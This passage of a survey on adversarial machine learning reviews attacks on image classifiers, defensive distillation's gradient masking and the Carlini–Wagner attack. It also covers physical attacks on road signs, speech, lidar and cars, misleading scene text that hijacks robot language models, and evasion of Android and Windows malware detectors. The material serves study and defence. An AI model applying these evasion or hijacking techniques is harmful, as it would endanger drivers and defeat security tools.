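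Their first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained deep networks on its customers' data. The group uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and after 36 hours had access to a network with 94.97 per cent accuracy, whose design they could not see. A surrogate whose training started from 150 other MNIST images was only 81.20 per cent accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples made with the surrogate, in which each pixel changed by up to 0.3. The group then repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had written on a laptop trackpad, in case the first result depended on similarities between the MNIST training and test images. This surrogate was only 67.00 per cent accurate, but the attack still succeeded 78.72 per cent of the time, so a surrogate evidently does not have to be a good classifier to be useful to an attacker.

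In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the attack to Amazon and Google services that did not claim to use only deep learning. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that each service misclassified in the black-box paper's tests, again with changes of 0.3. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

| Queries | Amazon, network as surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression as surrogate | Google, network as surrogate | Google, logistic regression as surrogate |
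|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, chosen more economically | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why a surrogate of the same type did so well after 800 queries. The group never found out what type of model Google used.

These were attacks on commercial systems only in a limited sense. Papernot and colleagues had trained all three models themselves, through the companies' services, on a public set of digits. They could not look inside the models, but they knew exactly what the task and training data were. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes Google's Prediction API, which was meant for customers' own data, from Cloud Vision, the company's ready-made image recognition service,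 which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The budget of 0.3 was also generous, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's design had little influence on the result, but in their own test on a digit network, with changes of 0.4, the attack's success rate ranged from 43.48 to 75.74 per cent depending on the surrogate. The highest rate came from an exact copy of the target's design, and the three lowest came from networks without convolutional layers. An attacker who can guess the general type of network therefore has an advantage, though the type is not hard to guess for images.

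They also investigated why the examples transferred. For each pixel, they compared the sign of the surrogate's gradient with the sign of the target's. The signs matched more often than chance would predict, especially in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and they matched more often as the surrogate's training progressed. Since the fast gradient sign method uses only these signs, a surrogate that matches enough of the target's signs will produce nearly the same perturbation as the target would.

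The attack needs far less information than copying the target exactly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had recovered the parameters of hosted models by solving equations, but they needed 108,200 queries for a small network with 2,225 parameters. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters, though these surrogates copied the target much less faithfully.

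### Defensive distillation

The group's other paper of November 2015, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), proposed a defence based on distillation, a method from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a larger one by training on the larger network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. For a picture of a 7, the probabilities might be 80 per cent for "seven" and 20 per cent for "one", so the small network also learns that this 7 looks somewhat like a 1. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size. They reasoned that small perturbations work because the network's gradients are large, and that the extra information in the probabilities would produce a smoother network with smaller gradients.

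The method adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax step that turns raw scores z into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it at that temperature to compute probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network on these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when putting the second network into use.

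In the reported experiments, the defence cut the saliency-map attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. The average minimum number of input features the attack had to change rose by 790 per cent for one network and 556 per cent for the other. With the best settings, the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. The defence worked with any ordinary network and needed only one round of retraining, and few other defences existed.

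The reduction in gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ should perhaps have raised suspicion, since much of it came from lowering the temperature after training. Suppose a network with two labels has learned at temperature 100 to give the right label a probability of 99.3 per cent. Its two raw scores differ by 500, because dividing by 100 leaves a difference of 5, and 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) is 0.993. At temperature 1, the same scores give the wrong label a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the effect by adding up the absolute values of the raw scores for each image. The total averaged 5.8 for an ordinary digit network and 482 for a distilled one.

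The change of temperature does not affect which label scores highest, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The boundary between labels therefore stays in place, and the change removes only the gradients an attacker would follow to reach it. Researchers call this gradient masking, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes defensive distillation as an example.

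The choice of attack also made the defence look stronger. In their original work on saliency maps, Papernot and colleagues had computed derivatives from the layer before softmax, because the probabilities gave poor information. Carlini and Wagner learned from them directly that they had used the probabilities to test distillation. The original version would also have failed, because it gives equal weight to all the wrong labels. If raising a pixel increases the target label's score by 10 but increases the score of a label with no chance of winning by 15, the attack rejects the pixel. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences by making the raw scores about T times larger.

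The black-box paper contains further evidence against the defence. The fast gradient sign method failed when Papernot and colleagues ran it directly on distilled digit networks, but it succeeded at all three temperatures they tried when they ran it on an ordinary surrogate and transferred the resulting examples. An attacker who knows less about a network should not do better against it, so the direct attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed.

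### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, released their attack in 2016 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy the following year. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change δ that would give an image x a chosen wrong label t. For changes measured in L2, they solved

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

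with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1, where

f(x′) = max(highest raw score of any label other than t − raw score of t, −κ)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score for t. With κ set to 0, the second term reaches zero when the score for t equals that highest score, and stays at zero if t scores higher. Because f uses the raw scores, softmax cannot push its gradient towards zero, whatever the temperature.

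They chose this function after comparing seven. The usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used, did worst. Its gradient was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but about 1/2 near the closest adversarial example, so c had to be enormous to start the search moving and was then far too large for the remaining steps.

The constant c sets how much weight a wrong label gets relative to a small change. Szegedy and colleagues had applied their constant to the size of the change instead, so raising it had the opposite effect. In the four-pixel linear classifier from the beginning of this report, the image has a score of 0.5, which the attacker wants to bring to zero. With c = 0.05, the best solution is a change of size 0.08, which lowers the score only to 0.25, so the attack fails. With c = 0.1, the best solution is a change of size 0.16, which reaches the boundary. A larger c leads to the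 same solution, because going past the boundary brings no further benefit.

In a deep network, if c is large, the search mostly moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest and ends up with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but found larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked for each image. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting change was within 5 per cent of the smallest they could find with any c.

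They needed workarounds for the other two measures of size, which do not suit gradient descent. For L0, they ran the L2 attack, found the pixel whose change contributed least, fixed it permanently at its original value and repeated the process on the remaining pixels until the attack failed. The saliency-map attack, by contrast, starts with no changed pixels and adds them. For L-infinity, penalising only the largest change made the search swing back and forth between two pixels, so they penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fell below it.

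The table gives the average size of the change needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The earlier attacks are the saliency-map attack for L0 and, for L-infinity, a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes repeated small steps. Every attack in the table always succeeded.

| Measure and images | Best earlier attack, ordinary network | Carlini and Wagner, ordinary network | Carlini and Wagner, distilled network |
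|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 45 | 16 | 19 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 58 | 13 | 15 |
| L2, MNIST | – | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no protection, which fairly describes their MNIST results. On CIFAR-10, distillation nearly doubled the change needed in L2 and L-infinity, but the L-infinity change was still only 0.023, or about 6 of the 255 steps in an image file. Their attacks succeeded on every image with changes that people could hardly see, although distillation had supposedly cut the attacker's success to 5 per cent.

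In the original tests on MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 reduced the saliency-map attack's success rate from 91 to 24 per cent, and raising it to 100 reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between the temperature and the size of the L2 change their attack needed.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation with examples made on an undefended network. Their attack can keep searching until the raw score of the target class exceeds every other score by a margin κ, so that the network misclassifies the example with high confidence. Nearly all such examples transferred between two ordinary digit networks once κ reached about 20, and from an ordinary network to a distilled one once it reached 40. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it directly with a strong attack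 and also show that confident examples from an undefended network do not transfer to it, tests that many later defences would fail.

The attack also worked on ImageNet, always producing the chosen label. When that label was picked at random, the largest change the L-infinity version made to any pixel value averaged 0.006, or about one and a half steps out of 255. Papernot and colleagues had earlier started their attack from a blank image and produced recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5, which they took as a sign that the saliency maps identified the features that matter for each digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with smaller changes and got no images that looked like digits, which cast doubt on that interpretation.

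### How much of this was new

Biggio and Roli complain that researchers rediscovered existing ideas. One of their examples is the use of surrogate models to get around defences such as distillation, an approach they trace to their own 2013 attack. Another is attacks that take repeated, projected gradient steps.

They are right about the basic idea of a surrogate, but "rediscovered" is not quite accurate, because the black-box paper cites the 2013 work and explains how it differs. Papernot and colleagues write that earlier attackers needed either the model's details or an independently collected training set. This is true of the inputs, since the 2013 attacker had to find real PDF files, but it gives the earlier work too little credit, because the target supplied the labels in both attacks.

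Papernot and colleagues added a way to generate the inputs from a small initial set, so the attacker no longer needed a representative collection. They also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the type of classifier, and they ran the attack against models hosted by other companies. Biggio and Roli reasonably question the method for generating inputs. Choosing the most informative examples to label is an established problem, called active learning, and they knew of no comparison between the new method and existing ones.

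The criticism about repeated steps applies less to Carlini and Wagner. They tried projecting each step back into the range of valid pixel values, but this was one of three options and they preferred another. Their attack belongs with the minimum-distance methods of Szegedy and colleagues. Their new contributions were to compare objectives systematically, add separate attacks for L0 and L-infinity to the one for L2, and use all three attacks to test a published defence that had seemed to work.

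The saliency-map attack also resembles early attacks on spam filters, which changed the most heavily weighted words first. Those weights were fixed, but Papernot and colleagues had to recompute the influence of every pixel after each change and make the network choose a particular one of nine wrong labels.

Flat outputs were the most damaging problem to recur. In 2013, they had stalled Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack and made small neural networks look more robust than they were. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues cited the 2013 paper as an example of attacks on systems that do not use deep learning. Their own distilled networks stopped gradient attacks in much the same way, and the team mistook this for robustness.

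## Attacks on cameras, microphones and other sensors, 2016 to 2026

Most early attacks on deep networks assumed that the attacker could set the numbers the network receives. Someone attacking a camera can only change what is in front of it, for example with a printed picture or a sticker, and usually cannot control the background. The printer, light, distance, viewing angle and camera then distort the pattern before it reaches the network. Very small changes by the attacker may disappear, because printers reproduce colours inexactly and cameras miss fine differences. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call an adversarial example's ability to survive such distortions "physical robustness".

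### Photographs of printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial examples would still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet pictures with full knowledge of the target network, Inception v3, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor lighting, from roughly straight on. They did not adjust the attacks for the printer or the camera.

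They compared three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The second attack repeats that step in increments of one brightness level, keeping every pixel within the budget. The third takes similar small steps towards the label the network rated least likely. The table gives the network's accuracy on 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack, with a budget of 16/255. The last column gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the network labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed.

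| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because repeated steps produce finer patterns that depend on exact pixel values. When they used only pictures on which an attack had already succeeded with high confidence, the single-step attack became more effective, leaving only 5.1 per cent accuracy on the photographs, but the other two became less effective. In separate tests on files, changing brightness or contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to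 80 or 90 per cent of those made with repeated steps.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using the single-step method could expect about two thirds of the photographed images to be mislabelled. But the network also mislabelled a fifth of the photographs of unaltered prints, so the attack caused only some of those errors. The researchers also showed some altered prints to a demonstration phone app that ran a different model. The app mislabelled them too, but the researchers did not report how often.

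*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers perturbed six ImageNet pictures, printed them and photographed the prints with an iPhone. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary attacks, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. The researchers then computed the loss from the network's output on the photographed print and applied the resulting gradient to the image file as if printing had changed nothing. This reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases. Six pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment shows that a hardly visible perturbation can survive printing if the attacker accounts for printing when computing it.

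### Optimising over many views

A perturbation computed for one view can even work against the attacker in another. The four-pixel classifier from the beginning of this report has weights (1, −2, 2, −1), and changing the pixels by −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 lowers its score by 0.6. If the camera moves so that the picture shifts one pixel to the right and the last pixel reappears on the left, each change falls on a weight of the opposite sign, and the perturbation raises the score by 0.6.

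An attacker who does not know which of the two views the camera will have can raise the first pixel by 0.1 and lower the third by 0.1. This lowers the score by 0.1 in both views. No other perturbation with the same limit per pixel guarantees a larger reduction, but this is only a sixth of the reduction from an attack on a single known view.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and looks for the altered input x′ that does best on average:

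maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here E is the average over the transformations, and P is the probability the network gives to y*, the label the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the altered and original inputs look after the same transformation, on a colour scale designed to match human perception. The constant λ sets how much this distance counts. At each step, the attack draws some transformations at random and averages the gradients computed through them.

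For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t produces a picture of the object from some viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method digitally. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures to make Inception v3 give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested each picture under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. Inception v3 gave the chosen label in 96.4 per cent of views on average. For ten 3D computer models, each altered separately for twenty wrong labels, the average was 83.4 per cent.

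They then printed two objects on a colour 3D printer, allowing for errors of up to 30 per cent in each colour channel, and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised it in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and recognised it in 10. The network always recognised unaltered prints of the same objects.

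Athalye and colleagues controlled the whole surface of each object, knew the network's parameters, and tested the objects in a laboratory. The simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the method did little to make the attack work on a camera approaching from far away. They warn that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range.

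### Eyeglasses and road signs

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues presented eyeglass frames at CCS in 2016 that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. The attacker could change only the pixels covered by the frames, but by any amount, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had changed every pixel slightly. Sharif and colleagues searched for a pattern that worked on a whole set of photographs of the wearer.

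They also restricted the pattern to colours that a printer could reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, they multiplied its distances from all the printable colours. The product is zero if the colour is printable, so adding these products to the attack's objective favours printable patterns. They tested the printed frames in a laboratory on research models, with the wearer facing the camera in steady light.

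Road signs are harder to attack because the camera moves and the weather changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed posters and stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. They solved

minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + N + E[J(f(x + T(M · δ)), y*)]

The mask M confines the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, N penalises unprintable colours as Sharif and colleagues' method does, and T moves the perturbation with the sign in each picture. The loss J falls as the classifier f becomes more confident in the wrong label y*. The average covers both real photographs of signs, taken from different distances and angles, and artificially varied ones, because simulation alone might miss some physical effects.

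To decide where to put the stickers, the group first let the attack alter any part of the sign but favoured altering few pixels. This showed which areas the classifier was most sensitive to. They then limited the changes to those areas and gave them shapes that passers-by might take for graffiti.

They photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also drove towards some of them at up to 20 miles per hour (32 kilometres per hour), filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified as the chosen speed limit.

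| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Standing still | Driving past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | US signs | 66.7 | – |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100 | 84.8 |
| Black and white stickers | German signs, with US stop signs added | 80 | 87.5 |

The attackers had trained both classifiers themselves and knew their parameters. They cropped every image to the sign by hand. With roughly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label about 70 per cent of the time on the first classifier and 60 per cent on the second. The car in the test only carried the phone, so the experiment did not show how an automated vehicle would behave.

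### The dispute over moving vehicles

In July 2017, the same month that the altered road signs appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks would hardly affect cars. They reasoned that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances as the car approaches, so if a perturbation works at only some distances, a majority vote over successive video frames will still find the sign.

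They tested this on YOLO, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. The group altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on office paper and photographed them. At half a metre, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of those altered with repeated gradient steps. At one and a half metres, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones. The group also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

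Lu and colleagues had thin evidence for their title. At the greater distance, YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs, so the attack had few detections to suppress. The attacks did not account for distance or angle, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on the detector wasted much of its effort on irrelevant outputs. Šrndić and Laskov had similarly overestimated a PDF detector in 2013 because an unsuitable attack failed against it. Lu and colleagues also asked whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions, and Athalye and colleagues soon showed that this was possible for a classifier.

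In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) followed with a stronger objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why the patterns fooled classifiers but not detectors. Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers received close crops scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself and never places the box exactly, so the pattern falls in a slightly different position each time. The detector also receives more detail and some of the surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

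In December, three of the four reported doing so. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed real stop signs while approaching them and computed patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score over many frames. They then printed three of the patterns, attached them to a real sign and drove past it. The table gives the share of images in which the detector found the sign, and the last column gives the same share for a smaller, unaltered stop sign nearby.

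| Pattern | Added to video files | Printed and filmed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked on the video files, but only the third made much difference on the road, and it changed the sign so drastically that a human driver would notice. When the group limited the changes to part of the sign, the attack usually failed. In the same month, Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method could fool YOLO. In a 2018 paper, they reported that YOLO missed the sign outdoors in 72.5 per cent of frames with a poster and 63.5 per cent with stickers.

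Distance and movement therefore protected detectors less than Lu and colleagues had first thought. But they were right that fooling a classifier with cropped images does not show that a detector will fail. All these success rates were measured on research models from 2017, so they are weak evidence of how the attacks would perform against the models in later vehicles.

### Hiding objects and people

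Lu and colleagues claimed the first adversarial examples against detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues cite earlier digital attacks on detection and segmentation from the same year. A segmentation network labels every pixel in an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues computed a single perturbation that removed pedestrians from a network's output for many street scenes while leaving most of the rest intact. The attacker had to add this perturbation to the image file, so the result does not show that the attack would work by changing the physical scene.

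In 2020, Kaidi Xu and colleagues printed a pattern on a T-shirt that prevented a YOLO detector from finding the wearer in 57 per cent of cases, even though the cloth creased as the person moved. The researchers controlled the shirt, knew the detector and filmed the tests themselves.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that an attacker puts on the camera instead of altering every object they want the network to misread. The sticker is less conspicuous than a printed pattern on a road sign, but the attacker needs physical access to the victim's camera.

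### Speech, medical images and laser sensors

Attacks on speech recognition developed much as attacks on cameras did. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made sounds that phones recognised as voice commands but people heard as an unintelligible voice. The targets were deployed products, but anyone nearby would hear that something was odd.

Two years later, Carlini and David Wagner made small changes to ordinary recordings to fool DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser. Knowing its parameters, they could make it transcribe any recording they tried as a phrase of their choice. The perturbation was on average about 31 decibels quieter than the original sound. The attack worked when they gave the altered files directly to the program but failed when they played them through a loudspeaker. Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma then averaged over simulated echoes and background noise, much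 as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over views, and made recordings that were still transcribed as short phrases of their choice when played aloud.

An attacker with access to a medical image file can alter it directly before a diagnostic program receives it. In 2018, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and cancer in photographs of skin. They succeeded both when they had full knowledge of the classifier and when they used a different classifier to design the attack. They argued that doctors or companies with legitimate access to the images might alter them to get a diagnosis that would let them claim a payment. The researchers had trained the classifiers themselves and did not attack a hospital's system.

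Many automated vehicles also measure distance with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. A pulse takes about 33 nanoseconds to reach an object five metres away and return, so an attacker who fires a second laser at the sensor with the right delay can create a false point at that distance. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues showed in a laboratory that they could create a limited number of such points. They then computed which arrangement of points would make Baidu's Apollo driving software report an obstacle just ahead, and succeeded about 75 per cent of the time.

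Cao and colleagues attacked the Apollo software with recorded sensor data and used a simulator to study how the vehicle would react. The false obstacle could make it brake hard or stay stopped. The group used a realistic laser, perception software and driving decisions, but tested them separately and did not attack a car on a road.

### From the detector to the whole vehicle

Even a successful attack on a detector may not affect a vehicle's driving, because the software tracks objects over time before it decides to brake. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the earlier stop-sign attacks tested in simulation made the vehicle run the sign. The researchers then redesigned the attack to account for the vehicle's motion and the sizes at which the sign appears during braking, and it did cause violations. These results support Lu and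 colleagues' concern about testing single images, but not their hope that the danger would disappear in a complete system.

In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported testing published attacks on traffic sign recognition against commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did not carry over to other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier papers suggested. The group traced part of the difference to the way some of these systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed its location.

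This kind of memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. If the detector misses the sign in 19 of 20 frames, most papers would report a 95 per cent success rate, but the car may have recognised and stored the sign in the remaining frame. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign, because the deception may need to succeed only briefly.

Attacks on real vehicles also tend to be easier to see than the academic literature suggests. The road-sign tests used visible posters and stickers that the researchers hoped people would ignore. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes, which fits most digital attacks but not these tests.

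### Robots that follow instructions

By 2025 researchers were attacking robots that run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output the robot's movements. An attack can change what the robot does at every step, and one error may affect the images the model receives next. Taowen Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a small coloured patch in the camera's view could reduce a robot arm's success rate on some simulated tasks to zero. They knew the model's parameters and ran most of their tests in simulation.

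Models that read text can also be attacked with ordinary words. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a study in which researchers placed misleading text in the robots' surroundings. They tested the attack on models that controlled a drone's emergency landing, an automated car and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. The attacker needs only a sign in the camera's view and does not have to break into the software.

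The method, called CHAI, searches for wording that changes the model's decision and then generates a sign with that wording. Unlike the turtle's surface pattern, the sign is meant to be legible. The attack works because the model fails to separate its operator's instructions from text in the scene, so making the model less sensitive to small pixel changes would not remove the weakness.

Research on these robots is growing, although few of the attacks have reached products. Waseda University's *New pages* describes two automatically updated lists of papers, one covering adversarial examples since September 2025 and the other covering the security of vehicles, drones and robots since 2013. The first list includes at least five papers from August 2026 on attacking or defending vision-language-action models. Waseda University also lists work from that month on detectors for thermal cameras, clothing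 that hides its wearer, and robots that obey instructions on a piece of paper.

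## Attacks on malware detectors, text, graphs and game-playing systems, 2016 to 2026

An image is still an image after an attacker brightens one pixel, but changing one byte of a program may stop it from running, and changing one word of a sentence may reverse its meaning. In Go, an attacker can make only legal moves. A gradient may still show which change would fool the model fastest, but the attacker may be unable to make that change or may have to make other changes with it.

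### Feature space and problem space

Security researchers distinguish between an object, such as a program or an email, and the list of numbers that a classifier receives in its place. The objects make up the problem space, and the lists make up the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into its list x = φ(z).

An attacker can set an image's pixels directly, so an image computed to fool a classifier is easy to produce. An Android malware detector may instead record which of several hundred thousand properties an app has, such as a permission or a web address. An attacker can easily compute a list of properties that the detector would accept as harmless, but building a working app with exactly those properties is much harder and may be impossible.

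Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that anyone designing a realistic attack has to specify:

1. Available transformations: the changes the attacker can make to the object, such as adding code but not removing any.
2. Preserved semantics: what the object still has to do or mean, along with the tests that check this.
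3. Plausibility: whether the altered object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: whether the attack survives ordinary processing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of unused code.

Earlier researchers had mentioned each of these, but not as a set. The attacker then looks for a sequence T of permitted transformations that minimises

f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η)

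where f is negative if the attack succeeds. The change the attacker wanted to make to the features is δ, and η is everything else that changed because the object had to remain valid. Pierazzi and colleagues call the components of η side-effect features.

Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 1.2 and flags anything above 0. The attacker finds a harmless property with weight −1.5. Adding it alone would lower the score to −0.3. But the code that has this property also needs two libraries and a permission, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. These raise the score to 0.3, so the detector still flags the app.

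Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its feature list exists. The reverse holds if the attacker can change every feature by any permitted amount, which is roughly true of pixels but not of programs. *Phantomware* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee an evading version of every malicious program against every detector, because a detector may catch all the working versions. A detector that flags every file is enough to prove this, so the result gives little information about how hard it is to evade a useful detector.

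### Android apps and Windows files

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted the saliency-map attack to Android malware. They trained their own networks on DREBIN, a public collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. To keep the apps working, they allowed the attack only to add features to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. The attack could add at most 20 features per app, and the average malicious app already had 62.

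The attack hid between 35 and 84 per cent of the malware that the network had previously caught, depending on the network's size and the share of malware in its training batches. Against the group's main network, which had two layers of 200 neurons, it hid between 63 and 69 per cent by adding about 14 features on average. Training only on manifest features raised the attack's success rate to as much as 99 per cent. Defensive distillation, which two of the group had proposed the year before, helped only a little. Retraining on adversarial examples helped most of the networks.

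Pierazzi and colleagues accept that adding lines to an app's manifest does not change its behaviour, but they object that a defender can undo the attack by finding and discarding permissions that the code never uses.

Other detectors read the raw bytes of a file. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis, Biggio, Roli and colleagues attacked one of these, MalConv, a deep network that detects Windows malware. The attack appends bytes to the end of the file, where they don't affect how the program runs.

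A byte's value is a code rather than a quantity, so increasing it slightly has no clear meaning. MalConv looks up each value in a table and replaces it with eight numbers learned in training. The attack computes the gradient of the malware score with respect to those eight numbers and draws a line from them in the direction that lowers the score. Among the byte values whose eight numbers lie in that direction, it chooses the one closest to the line. It repeats this for each appended byte.

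Appending 10,000 bytes, under 1 per cent of the network's input, let 60 per cent of 200 malicious files evade detection. Random bytes had little effect. The target was probably easier to fool than the original MalConv, because the group had trained it on fewer files and halved its maximum input size. But the end of the file was a poor place to attack, because the gradient was much larger near the beginning. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) reports that MalConv gave weight to parts of a file known to be useless for detection, and that changing a few bytes let most of the tested files evade it.

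Later attacks worked without the gradient. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) describes a genetic algorithm that only queries the detector. It inserts content into the malware where the Windows file format allows this without affecting execution, so the attacker does not have to run every version to check that it still works.

### Testing whether the malware still works

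Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack to meet their four constraints. It takes pieces of code from harmless Android apps, together with everything each piece refers to, and transplants them into a malicious app. Each piece is placed behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs. The condition is hard to evaluate without running the program, which keeps a code analyser from recognising the transplanted code as unused and removing it.

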